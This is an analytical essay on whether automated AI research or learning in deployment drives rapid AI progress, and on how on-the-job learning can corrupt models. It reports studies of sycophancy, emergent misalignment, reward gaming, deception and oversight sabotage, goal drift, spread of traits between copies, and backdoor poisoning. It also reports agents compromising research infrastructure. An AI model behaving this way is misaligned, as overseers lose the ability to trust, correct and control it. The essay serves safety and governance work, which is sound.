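Forethought expects the AI that comes out of the rapid phase to be very good at learning jobs, but not to know most of them already. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning algorithm to master both chess and Go, though a network trained on chess can't play Go. The Transformer began with text and now also works for images, audio and robot control. Human learning evolved on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory. In all these cases, the method of learning worked in very different domains, while the trained system stayed specialised.

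A company could therefore develop a sample-efficient learner on code and mathematics, then test it on something very different, such as World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or a government's complicated computer systems. It would keep whatever transferred, repeat the process, and use a few real jobs as a final check. This is also a reply to Reed's doubt that automated researchers could recognise a good continual-learning algorithm without a diverse set of real problems to test it on. The tasks that AI can do and check on a computer are already diverse and, unlike evolution, the company can measure transfer directly.

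The research-first view depends on this premise more than on any other, and the examples support only part of it. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself, with exact rules and a clear result each time. Transformers needed large datasets in each new field. These cases show that a learning method can move between fields, but neither method learned the new field from little experience. Humans do learn that way, but evolution produced the human brain through a very long series of encounters with the real world, the kind of experience Reed says a data centre lacks.

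Forethought lists several ways to close the gap. AI could learn more from what is in its context, practise on synthetic data derived from a few real examples, or search for an entirely new approach. Training from scratch could also become more efficient, but Forethought is unsure whether that alone would reach human level, because it isn't clear how much the sample efficiency of language models has improved so far. Forethought expects some combination of these to work, given how many options there are and how much automated research effort would go into them.

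### Collecting experience quickly

If an AI learns efficiently, collecting enough field data might take only months. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months, which would yield about 300 years of experience per job. To learn skills specific to one particular role, the AI would have to shadow the person in that role, as an apprentice would, which would be slower.

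How much a system could learn from those 300 years of recordings depends on its sample efficiency. If it learned as efficiently as a person, it would gain the equivalent of seven or eight full careers, but if it needed a thousand times as much experience, it would learn only about as much as a person does in four months on the job. The plan therefore works only if the research phase has already solved sample efficiency, or nearly solved it.

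The recordings would also cover many people, but each for only a short time. A problem that a bookkeeper meets once in a career would turn up about eight times, which should be enough for a good learner. But no recording would last long enough to include the audit. An AI could learn from the recordings to work about as well as the people in them, but to do better than those people at lending or medicine, it would still have to wait for outcomes.

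Money probably isn't the main obstacle. Covering 1,000 occupations would take a million people. Paying each of them $5,000 (an assumed figure) would cost $5 billion, less than a third of the revenue Anthropic reportedly earned in the third quarter of 2026.

Getting permission to train on companies' private data could be harder. This data often sets a company apart from its competitors, and many AI suppliers now win business customers by promising never to train on it. Forethought expects that many companies would agree for a high enough price, because AI trained on the data could create far more value across the economy than the company could by using the data alone. The AI company might pay in its own shares.

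A high price doesn't always persuade companies to sell their data, as a toy example in Forethought's notes shows. Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each make $1 a year from sandwiches. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise to $9, and if only two sell, they rise to $5. When only two sell, the third has the one scarce ingredient and can take $4 of the $5, leaving the other two with $1 between them instead of the $2 they made before. So no pair wants to sell without the third. Even if all three have agreed to sell, at least one of them gets $3 or less and would do better by holding out for $4. Forethought is unsure how realistic this is.

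An exclusive deal is more promising. The AI company would train a model on one firm's data, and only that firm could use it. Forethought thinks firms would accept this because it preserves their advantage, although learning would be slower than if they pooled their data. The larger consequence for the deployment loop is that each firm would have its own fork, which the AI company couldn't merge with the others. AI could therefore automate the economy without any single model learning every job.

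Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion in the data centre. Once one firm in an industry had adopted AI, its rivals would soon have to follow. But employees might resist, regulators might delay the use of customers' data, and human managers might be slow. The guess depends on the efficient learner existing by then, so it doesn't support the idea that today's models could automate those industries in a year if firms handed over their data.

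### Whether weak learners could invent a better one

Patel doubts that the research loop could invent such a learner. In the December 2025 essay, Patel compares the plan to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. People have worked on the problem for most of a century, and the plan relies on a million automated researchers solving it without the basic ability to learn that every child has.

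Patel also notes that AI companies pay for training in web browsing, Excel and PowerPoint, none of which an automated AI researcher especially needs. Patel takes this as a sign that the companies expect models to keep generalising poorly and learning little on the job. A simpler explanation is that customers will pay for a model that can use Excel now. Companies might buy the training for that reason even if they expected a much better learner within two years.

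A commenter under the essay, who expects something like a slower version of *AI 2027*, replied that the automated researchers only have to speed up ordinary research and don't need a flash of insight. If learning on the job is 5 to 15 years away at the current pace, AI that writes nearly all the code and helps to analyse experiments might shorten that to 1 to 3 years. Current systems may not provide this fivefold speed-up, but it doesn't require the automated researchers to learn as children do.

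The commenter also replied that Patel should consider the company's whole fleet of copies, which may learn well even if a single copy learns badly. Copies at work would notice that customers keep running into some weakness. Other copies would build training environments to address it, with the labour of thousands of engineers, and the company would train the next version of the model on them. The fleet might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to acquire a skill, but it would have tens of thousands of copies collecting that data.

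Suppose a person takes a year to learn the skill and the fleet has 20,000 copies using it. Together the copies gather the required 1,000 work-years in about 18 days, and then the company still has to build the environments and train the model. For skills that many customers need, the fleet could easily learn faster than a person, despite needing so much more experience.

An example from Patel's essay shows where this stops working. A biologist spends part of her day deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. But each lab prepares its slides differently, and next week the biologist will have another small task specific to her lab. If only two copies work there, they gather two work-years of experience a year, so at the same rate of learning they would need 500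 years. The fleet could learn what slides look like in general, but it would need a better way of learning to pick up one lab's habits from a few examples. The commenter adds that a fleet can't send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars, so it couldn't learn to win one this way.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected to Patel's earlier essay, from June 2025, on different grounds. Lambert sees learning on the job mainly as a matter of building better systems around models. Given enough context, good retrieval and strong reasoning, a model with fixed weights might do what a person does by learning, without a new algorithm for continual learning. The recent progress at Earthborne Rangers, where models improved by using their own notes, fits this view. Skills like playing the saxophone, Patel's example, are the obvious difficulty for it. If Lambert is right about most office work, less remains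 to be invented in the research loop than Patel thinks. The deployment loop would also change, because many lessons would stay in customers' files instead of the shared weights.

### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Eleven brought up computing power as a possible limit on automated research, and five brought up data. One of the five, who worked at a leading AI company, said data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you".

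These numbers are weak evidence against Reed's argument. The interviewers asked about the path to automating AI research, and Reed is mostly writing about what happens after that. Researchers who didn't mention data may also have had no view on it. The interviews took place before most of the growth in automated research during 2026, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

The answers about release are more useful here, because a company that keeps its best models to itself gives up the experience that customers would provide. Of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. Ten of the 25 mentioned that serving customers takes limited computing power away from research. Ten also mentioned the need for revenue and investment, which pushes companies towards release.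 Four saw value in specialised uses outside the company, and one of them noted that AI companies have very little expertise in any field except AI. This is close to Reed's argument, except that the company would have a commercial motive to release the model, because its customers know what to do with it.

Field and colleagues also asked people what would change their minds. One researcher at a large technology company would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if models became better at judging research ideas in an area whose papers they hadn't trained on. A startup founder would watch for models' abilities becoming more even across fields. Both observations would help show whether skill transfers, which is where Reed and Forethought disagree. A doctoral student added that confirming a result in drug discovery can take months or years of laboratory work, so milestones there would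 probably come later than in AI research.

### Three possible sequences

These positions imply different orders of events. Forethought expects research to come first, and so does Kokotajlo, who predicted that automated research would lead to learning on the job sooner. Reed expects deployment to come first in most fields. Patel holds a similar view but thinks people must first invent a workable form of continual learning. In the commenter's fleet, the two loops feed each other from the start, with automated research fixing the problems found in the field.

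| Sequence | What happens | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Research first | Automated research produces an efficient learner, which then picks up other jobs from a few months of field data | AI does most AI research and progress in coding speeds up, but models need as many examples as before to learn an unfamiliar job |
| Deployment first | Skill in each field grows only as fast as AI gains experience there | A model becomes expert within weeks in a field that offers no good simulator and where its developer had no customers |
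| Both together | Copies at work reveal weaknesses, automated researchers build training to correct them, and improved copies return to work | Either loop keeps the same pace outside computing when the company cuts it off from the other |

A company could test the research-first sequence long before an explosion. It would choose several occupations, keep all related sessions and environments out of training, and count how many worked examples each new learning method needs to reach a fixed standard in those occupations. If the count fell quickly, that would support Forethought, even if the models started out poor at the jobs. If it stayed level while the company's research accelerated, Reed's argument would look much stronger. The gains at Earthborne Rangers are a small result of this kind in Forethought's favour, but a board game has fixed rules and a reliable score, so the test needs to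 include jobs where other people judge the work.

An AI company would have to test Reed's sequence in a field that is new to it. It would train one model on old records, which many firms could supply, and compare it with a second model trained on the same records and then deployed for a few months. If the first model could do most of what the second could, AI companies could buy much of the experience that Reed expects them to gain slowly. If the second did much better, especially in sales, management or other jobs that depend on people's reactions, buying records wouldn't be enough.

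Learning in deployment and AI research currently seem to work together, at least in programming, where Cursor's live training depended on its staff to fix the reward. The two routes to takeoff are also hardest to tell apart in programming, because the company's own engineers do the same work as its customers. A company could test whether the two processes depend on each other in another field, such as bookkeeping, by giving one group of automated researchers access to customers' sessions and another group only simulated sessions. It could then compare how quickly each group improved the model's work for firms that neither group had seen.

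## Finding harmful changes that come from learning on the job

Experience at work can teach a model bad habits as well as useful skills, and pooling that experience would spread both. Bad habits can be hard to spot because some improve the figures a company uses to judge the model. Other warning signs depend on the cause. The job may reward the wrong behaviour, a narrow lesson may have wide effects, an agent may revise its own goals, or a habit may spread from copy to copy.

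### When users reward the wrong behaviour

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree and please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers had tested several small changes to the training separately and then combined them, as they did for each update. The changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

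A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings are useful. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the main signal gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 1. The main signal alone favours the honest answer. If the company adds the two signals with equal weight, the flattering answer scores 1.6 and the honest one 1.5, so training makes flattery more likely.

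The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried it in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same approval that the new training signal rewarded.

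OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback, and says about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, staff could see the problem, and they changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later promised to block releases over behaviour problems like this one even when A/B tests look good.

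This was a single release, not a model retrained daily, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. But the episode still shows that user feedback can push a shared model in a direction its developer doesn't want while the usual measures look fine. OpenAI began the rollback four days after it began the release. With a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, a company would have trained about 19 more checkpoints in that time, each building on the last.

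Other jobs have their own bad incentives. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and that people in sales often get better at manipulation. In a mild example from AI, Cursor's Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid tool calls.

A gap between the reward and an independent measure of the work is a sign of harmful change. If bakery owners approve more of the bookkeeper's entries while accountants who recheck a sample find more errors, the model is probably learning to please the owners. The accountants must not supply the reward, or the model could learn to please them too.

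### Narrow lessons with wide effects

A bad habit learned on one job may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, known as emergent misalignment, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, extended the experiment to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each field, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on the different sets and tested each version on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned behaviour. The versions trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned,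 while those trained on correct answers did not. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on bad car advice. When it was asked for ten quick ways to get money, its first three ideas were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for learning on the job, because users are also most likely to accept subtle errors.

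The effect doesn't require examples of bad answers to copy. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and it too became misaligned. Few real customers would reward errors so consistently. In a more realistic experiment, models trained to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but a company that relied on the main misalignment test would have missed the change because the models scored 0% on it.

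Wang and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in a training set of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. It could serve as an early warning, because it rose noticeably when only 5% of the data was bad and the model's answers still scored 0% for misalignment. Training on only about 120 examples of secure code then removed nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

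Later work gives reasons to doubt both the warning sign and the cure. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal changes that different training sets cause. In one model, bad medical advice and bad financial advice caused very similar changes, but bad medical advice and insecure code caused changes with almost nothing in common. Cancelling the insecure-code pattern in the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. A detector built from known cases could therefore miss a new one.

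Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model alternately on bad and good financial advice. Just 40 good examples seemed to correct the model's misalignment and even prevent it from returning. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign a corrected model again. A company would therefore need to keep checking a model after correcting it, though this doesn't disprove OpenAI's result, which came from a different model and different data.

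Even the standard measure is open to question. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports on models trained on odd but harmless preferences. Between 4.5% and 5.9% of the models' coherent answers counted as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study of malicious code. Harmless data may really cause misalignment, or the test may partly measure general disruption from fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour across eight models and 13 training sets. It found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways, which a single score doesn't show.

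Two results suggest where to look first. Li and colleagues found that prompts drew more harmful answers the closer they were to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined each of three subjects with each of four tasks, such as giving advice and summarising. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. If the bookkeeper has learned to give bad tax advice, its health advice may therefore reveal the problem sooner than its summaries of tax rules.

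### Agents that revise their own goals

A model's goals could also change without any reward for bad behaviour. Suppose the bookkeeper has instructions to help its client and keep honest records, and the bakery's owner asks it to move a December repair bill into January. It might settle the conflict by putting the client's wishes first. If it has a lasting memory, it could turn that decision into a rule and apply it to a tax return the next month.

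*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a more far-reaching version, which Richard Ngo named value systematisation, in which an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Some people do this when they move from ordinary moral intuitions to utilitarianism and come to care mainly about maximising welfare. This might lead to greater concern for animals, but an extreme version could justify mass killing to end all suffering. The process could start when an agent's goals conflict, when its instructions don't cover a situation, or when its view of the world changes. For example, an AI that valued conscious welfare might stop believing in consciousness.

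One objection is that an agent can plan how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worth achieving, and developers could train it not to question instructions. The essay argues that planning often involves dropping subgoals, so a capable agent will have some practice at questioning goals. It acknowledges that this may not extend to the agent's highest goals, and that other researchers disagree. Some developers also invite reflection. Anthropic, for example, writes in Claude's constitution that it hopes Claude will endorse its core values after thinking them over.

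This mechanism has the weakest evidence of the four. The essay supports it with arguments and human examples, but not with an experiment in which an agent's goals changed this way. Such changes might also be rare. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* suggests that an AI might adopt dangerous goals only when given an unusually ambitious real task, which testing before release may not include. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel compares developers to parents, who can't control what their children learn in the world and hope they have given them good enough values.

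If the agent keeps written notes, a sign of harmful change would be a note that turns one decision into a general rule or changes the order of its priorities. If its memory isn't readable, the company could give it the same dilemmas every few weeks, once with its memory on and once with it off. A growing difference between the two sets of answers would show that something in the memory was changing its choices. If the weights change too, the company also has to include the original checkpoint in the comparison.

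### Habits that spread between copies

Copies of a model can influence one another even if nobody retrains them. For a time, xAI's chatbot Grok often referred to itself as "MechaHitler" on X. Redwood Research treats this as an odd trait that spread between instances through the internet during deployment. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes chatbots that took on a mystical "spiral" persona and encouraged users to share prompts that would bring it out in other chats. Users carried that persona from one copy to the next, but copies that shared a memory store or weight updates could pass it on directly.

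The essay summarises Alex Mallen's argument that some harmful goals are especially likely to spread. An AI that wants long-term influence, unlike one that only wants tidy invoices, has a reason to give other copies the same goal. Spreading a goal this way requires more planning and stealth than current systems usually show, and Redwood Research considers consistent misalignment of this kind quite unlikely for now. But it expects the risk to rise with capability and thinks companies should prepare. It reviewed risk reports or model documentation from five companies, and only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed misalignment spreading during deployment.

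The method of pooling affects which habits survive. Averaging nearly erases a strange habit that only one fork has, just as it does a rare lesson, but it preserves a habit that many forks have learned, such as hiding discrepancies from clients who like tidy accounts. Bad incentives in a common job may therefore endanger the shared model more than one badly behaved fork does.

If a habit spread between copies, it would appear in copies whose own work gives them no reason to have it. To check, the company could exclude some copies from all sharing. A habit that appeared only in the copies that shared would probably have spread through sharing, while one that also appeared in the excluded copies would more likely have come from the job itself.

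### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The company could try to stop a habit from spreading by removing every session that shows it. This may not be enough because of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the filtered output acquired the trait too. Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through numbers, code and written reasoning.

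The usual explanation is that the two models start with the same weights. Training the teacher to love owls slightly changes many weights, including some that affect which numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can learn to imitate those numbers through similar changes, which also make it love owls. A student with different starting weights would need different changes to imitate the numbers.

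Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this by varying what teacher and student had in common. They used small models with 160 million weights and measured how likely each student was to name the teacher's favourite animal. They then counted the students that scored higher than every control student, whose teachers had no such preference:

| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
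|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared base is therefore not essential, but it makes the effect much stronger. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two models from different families. In the deployment loop, all the copies start from the same weights, the condition in which transfer is strongest. If one bookkeeper learned to hide discrepancies, the company could delete every session that involved a discrepancy, train the shared model on the remaining routine invoices, and still pass on some of the habit.

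Researchers still dispute how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a low-rank adapter (LoRA is the standard method for training such adapters). Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights, though in a much smaller model. Even if the effect did require adapters, it would still be a concern here, because adapters are the cheapest way to store each customer's lessons in weights.

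Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with an empty prompt, compared with 9% for the untrained model. Such a trait might rarely appear in use, but a test with the wrong system prompt could also miss it.

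Askin and colleagues tried a form of distillation in which the student writes all the training text and the teacher only scores each token. Misalignment still passed from teacher to student, and more strongly than when the student trained on text the teacher had written. A reviewer reading all the training text would have seen only the student's own writing. The method could also transfer alignment, as an aligned teacher restored it in misaligned students.

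To detect the hidden transfer of a trait, a company would have to examine the trained model as well as its data. It could train a second model on similar data from copies known to lack the trait, and compare the two. Nobody has yet shown whether merging lessons from a thousand different copies would dilute a trait or reinforce it.

### Tampering by contributors

Some contributors might corrupt the shared model on purpose. Patel worries that users could plant backdoors, which are hidden triggers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of attack in a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor. The largest model had over 40 times as much training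 data as the smallest, so the 250 documents were a far smaller share of its data. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern in fine-tuning.

The results show that a company can't assume a contributor has little influence just because it supplies a tiny part of the data. They don't show that a customer could plant a more dangerous backdoor through ordinary work sessions, because the backdoors tested were simple and triggered only low-stakes behaviour, and the models were small by today's standards. A backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger, so good behaviour in everyday work is weak evidence that a model has none.

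A model can be corrupted without an attacker. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, warned that absorbing what a returning copy had learned could corrupt the original. For example, a copy that spent a year collecting debts might learn both payment law and effective ways of frightening people. The company would want to keep only the knowledge of payment law, but both might be spread over the same weights.

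### Flaws that pass to successors in the research loop

One flawed system could do more damage through automated AI research than through learning in deployment. An AI researcher might write training data for the next model, design its practice tasks and choose its reward. A flaw in that researcher could then affect every copy of the next model, whereas a flawed AI bookkeeper would be only one of many contributors to it.

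Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested how long a trait can last in such a chain. They trained a model to love owls, had it write numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers. That copy then wrote the numbers used to train the next, and the process continued for ten generations. The owl-trained model mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

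When the researchers removed the standard system prompt, the tenth-generation model stopped mentioning owls, but a measurement of its internal activity still showed the trait. They then took the difference in internal activity between a tenth-generation model and the original model and added it to the original's activity. The original began to mention owls, even without the prompt. A company that tested only behaviour between generations could conclude too early that a flaw was gone.

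The experiment followed only three chains, two of them chosen because their first models produced plenty of usable data, and the trait was harmless. Every generation also started from the same base model, whereas an AI company may give a new model new starting weights, which would probably weaken this hidden way of passing on traits. But an AI researcher that sets the training tasks and rewards has more direct ways to influence its successor. The owl preference faded with nothing to reinforce it, but a flaw that earned a higher score in each generation might grow stronger.

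### How learning on the job could make AI safer

Continual learning could also help developers correct mistakes. OpenAI fixed GPT-4o by first adding instructions and then withdrawing the whole update. If a model kept learning, developers could train it against the specific fault as soon as the fault appeared. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that companies might also give a model a little training in good character each day before putting it back to work. The quick recovery in OpenAI's experiments is encouraging, but a model that is good at learning new skills may not be as good at learning to behave well.

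Written memories would show people what an agent had concluded and what it thought worth keeping. A commenter on the essay suggested that an agent's choice of what to keep may reveal its values better than its answers do, because the choice is harder to fake. For example, if the bookkeeper kept a list of owners who never check their accounts, its developer would want to know why.

A lasting memory could also improve an agent's explanations of its own behaviour. Some companies remove a model's reasoning from its context once it has answered, so when someone later asks why it did something, the model may have to guess. An AI bookkeeper with a detailed record could look up why it split an invoice in March. Its explanation would be useful only if the model was honest, but an auditor could at least compare the explanation with the invoice and the notes from that day.

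## Placing checks along each loop

Bad habits can enter a model at many stages, and at each one somebody could see what is happening, slow it down or stop it. The AI company controls most of these stages, but customers, data-centre operators and outside inspectors can also influence some of them.

### The research loop, from chips to release

Automated research needs computing power for experiments. Executives divide this power among projects, and the data centre's operator can measure its use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists the distribution of computing power among the easier things for a company to track, and suggests that governments collect such figures confidentially. The figures would show a shift towards automated research but not what the research was about.

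Limiting the computing for one model may barely reduce a company's total. In August, OpenAI confined GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI wanted to secure Astra, not to slow research. A regulator who wanted to slow research would have to limit the total. Chan and colleagues suggest working with data-centre operators on ways to pause particular research workloads, but warn that a government could abuse such powers to hold back every company except a favoured one.

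Research leaders decide what the chips work on. OpenAI writes that people still set its priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. A log of major decisions, with AI's part in each, would show if this changed. The log would take little effort to keep, but it would miss the earlier influence a model has when it finds and summarises the options a person chooses from. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying that researchers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world".

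Engineers and automated reviewers check the code that AI writes. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so to check all of it, each person would have to review about 25 hours of agent work in an eight-hour day. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code rose while reviewers' comments per line fell.

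One proposed check is the comprehension audit, which resembles the oral defence of a thesis. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to the training recipe, and the people responsible explain it without help from AI. They must thoroughly understand its design and behaviour, but they don't have to explain the model's inner workings beyond what the industry understands. If they fail, work on that piece stops until they can explain it. A team that keeps failing loses its authority to release and has to roll back affected releases. Auditing only a sample keeps the workload modest, but the audits could miss flaws in work that wasn't picked, and people who understand a design well could still overlook a fault in it.

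Within a company, the staff who grant permissions control how AI is used. Listing what each AI agent may do and recording its attempts to get around those limits would show how far the company relies on its AI systems and how they behave. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so inspectors need access to the company.

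They can learn a lot this way, but slowly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, though other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

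METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review in November, almost four months after that date.

The training team can stop work on a successor. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, for example, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while some other research continued. An inspector at this stage could examine the data, tasks and rewards that AI researchers had written for the next model. But inspecting only large training runs would miss a series of small improvements made afterwards.

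The last point for a check is release, where outside testing is most familiar. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with 10 business days of access. A company that merged every night would produce about a dozen newer versions during such a test. Testing at release also comes too late to affect what staff have already done with the model in-house.

### The deployment loop, from consent to shared notes

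Customers control the first point in this loop, because they can refuse to let an AI company train on their sessions. That gives them the bargaining power Reed sees in valuable data, though discounts or the threat of losing the best models could weaken it. A customer's consent also doesn't cover other people whose information is in the data. If the bakery agrees to share its books, it also shares its flour supplier's prices without the supplier's consent.

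Data engineers choose which sessions to keep for training. This step is probably the most informative place to inspect, since a person can still read what the model will learn from before training changes the weights. But if 10,000 firms each run 40 sessions a day, checking even one in a thousand means reading 400 a day. Even a careful reader would also miss the hidden traits that one model can pass to another through harmless-looking text.

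The training team writes the reward signal. One reward may apply to millions of sessions, so an inspector can learn a lot from a small amount of code. But as Jackson and colleagues found with Composer, a model can also exploit how a company collects data and turns it into a score, so an inspector also needs a record of the model's behaviour over time.

Each fork is tied to one customer's work, though the AI company usually stores it. Testing a fork can reveal a bad lesson before it reaches other firms. Ten minutes of testing for each of 10,000 forks would take nearly 70 machine-days every night. Even that would not be enough, because a fork that is safe alone can become unsafe when merged with other models. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack of this kind and concludes that developers must also test the merged model.

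The company's engineers run the merge pipeline, where all the changes to the shared weights come together, so they can record every contribution and hold back the merged model. The company decides when to release it, and longer testing leaves customers with an older model. But frequent releases can make it harder for users to know when to trust the model. *Update Opacity* (2026) points out that users learn this over time, and that an update can make what they learned wrong. An owner who has learned that the bookkeeper is careful with tax but careless with deposits might check the wrong entries after a merge.

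Notes that agents write to a shared store can bypass all the checks on weights. Customers' administrators decide which agents may write to the store, and a new note can influence other copies of the model within minutes. *RADE* (2026) recommends keeping recent facts and preferences outside the model, changing the weights much more slowly, and placing a governance layer between the two. An inspector at that layer could read a lesson while it was still easy to delete.

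### What oversight of one loop leaves open

The last column of the table covers the case where the research loop has checks designed for learning in deployment, and the deployment loop has checks designed for automated research.

| Point | Who controls it | Main cost of a check | With oversight designed for the other loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research loop** | | | |
| Computing for experiments | Executives and data-centre operators | Disclosure of plans; slower research if capped | Open |
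| Research agenda | Research leaders | Record-keeping | Open |
| Review of AI-written code | Engineers and automated reviewers | Researchers' time | Open, except for code that runs the merge |
| Internal use | Staff who grant permissions | Months of access for inspectors | Open, unless internal copies feed the merge |
| Training of the successor | Training team | Delay | Partly covered if it uses customers' sessions |
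| Release | Executives | Days or weeks of delay | Covered |
| **Deployment loop** | | | |
| Customer consent | Customers | Less data, or a higher price for it | Open |
| Data intake | Data engineers | Privacy and readers' time | Open |
| Reward signal | Training team | Constant monitoring | Covered before release, open afterwards |
| Forks | AI company and customer | Computing for thousands of tests | Open |
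| Merge pipeline | Engineers | Slower merges and some lost lessons | Open |
| Release of the merged model | Executives | Older models for customers | Covered for the first version only |
| Shared memory | Customers' administrators | Readers' time | Open |

Inspectors who watched only internal research might see no acceleration there, even if the model was improving every night through merging. If they watched only releases, they would miss a system that staff used in-house and never sold.

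Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, make a related argument against relying on pre-release tests. They warn that with continual learning, a safe model could become unsafe if users poison its data or it accidentally loses some of its safety training. They want to add oversight of whole organisations and cloud services to the existing checks on models. This proposal fits the table well, since one AI company controls most of the points in both loops.

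### Checks at the merge

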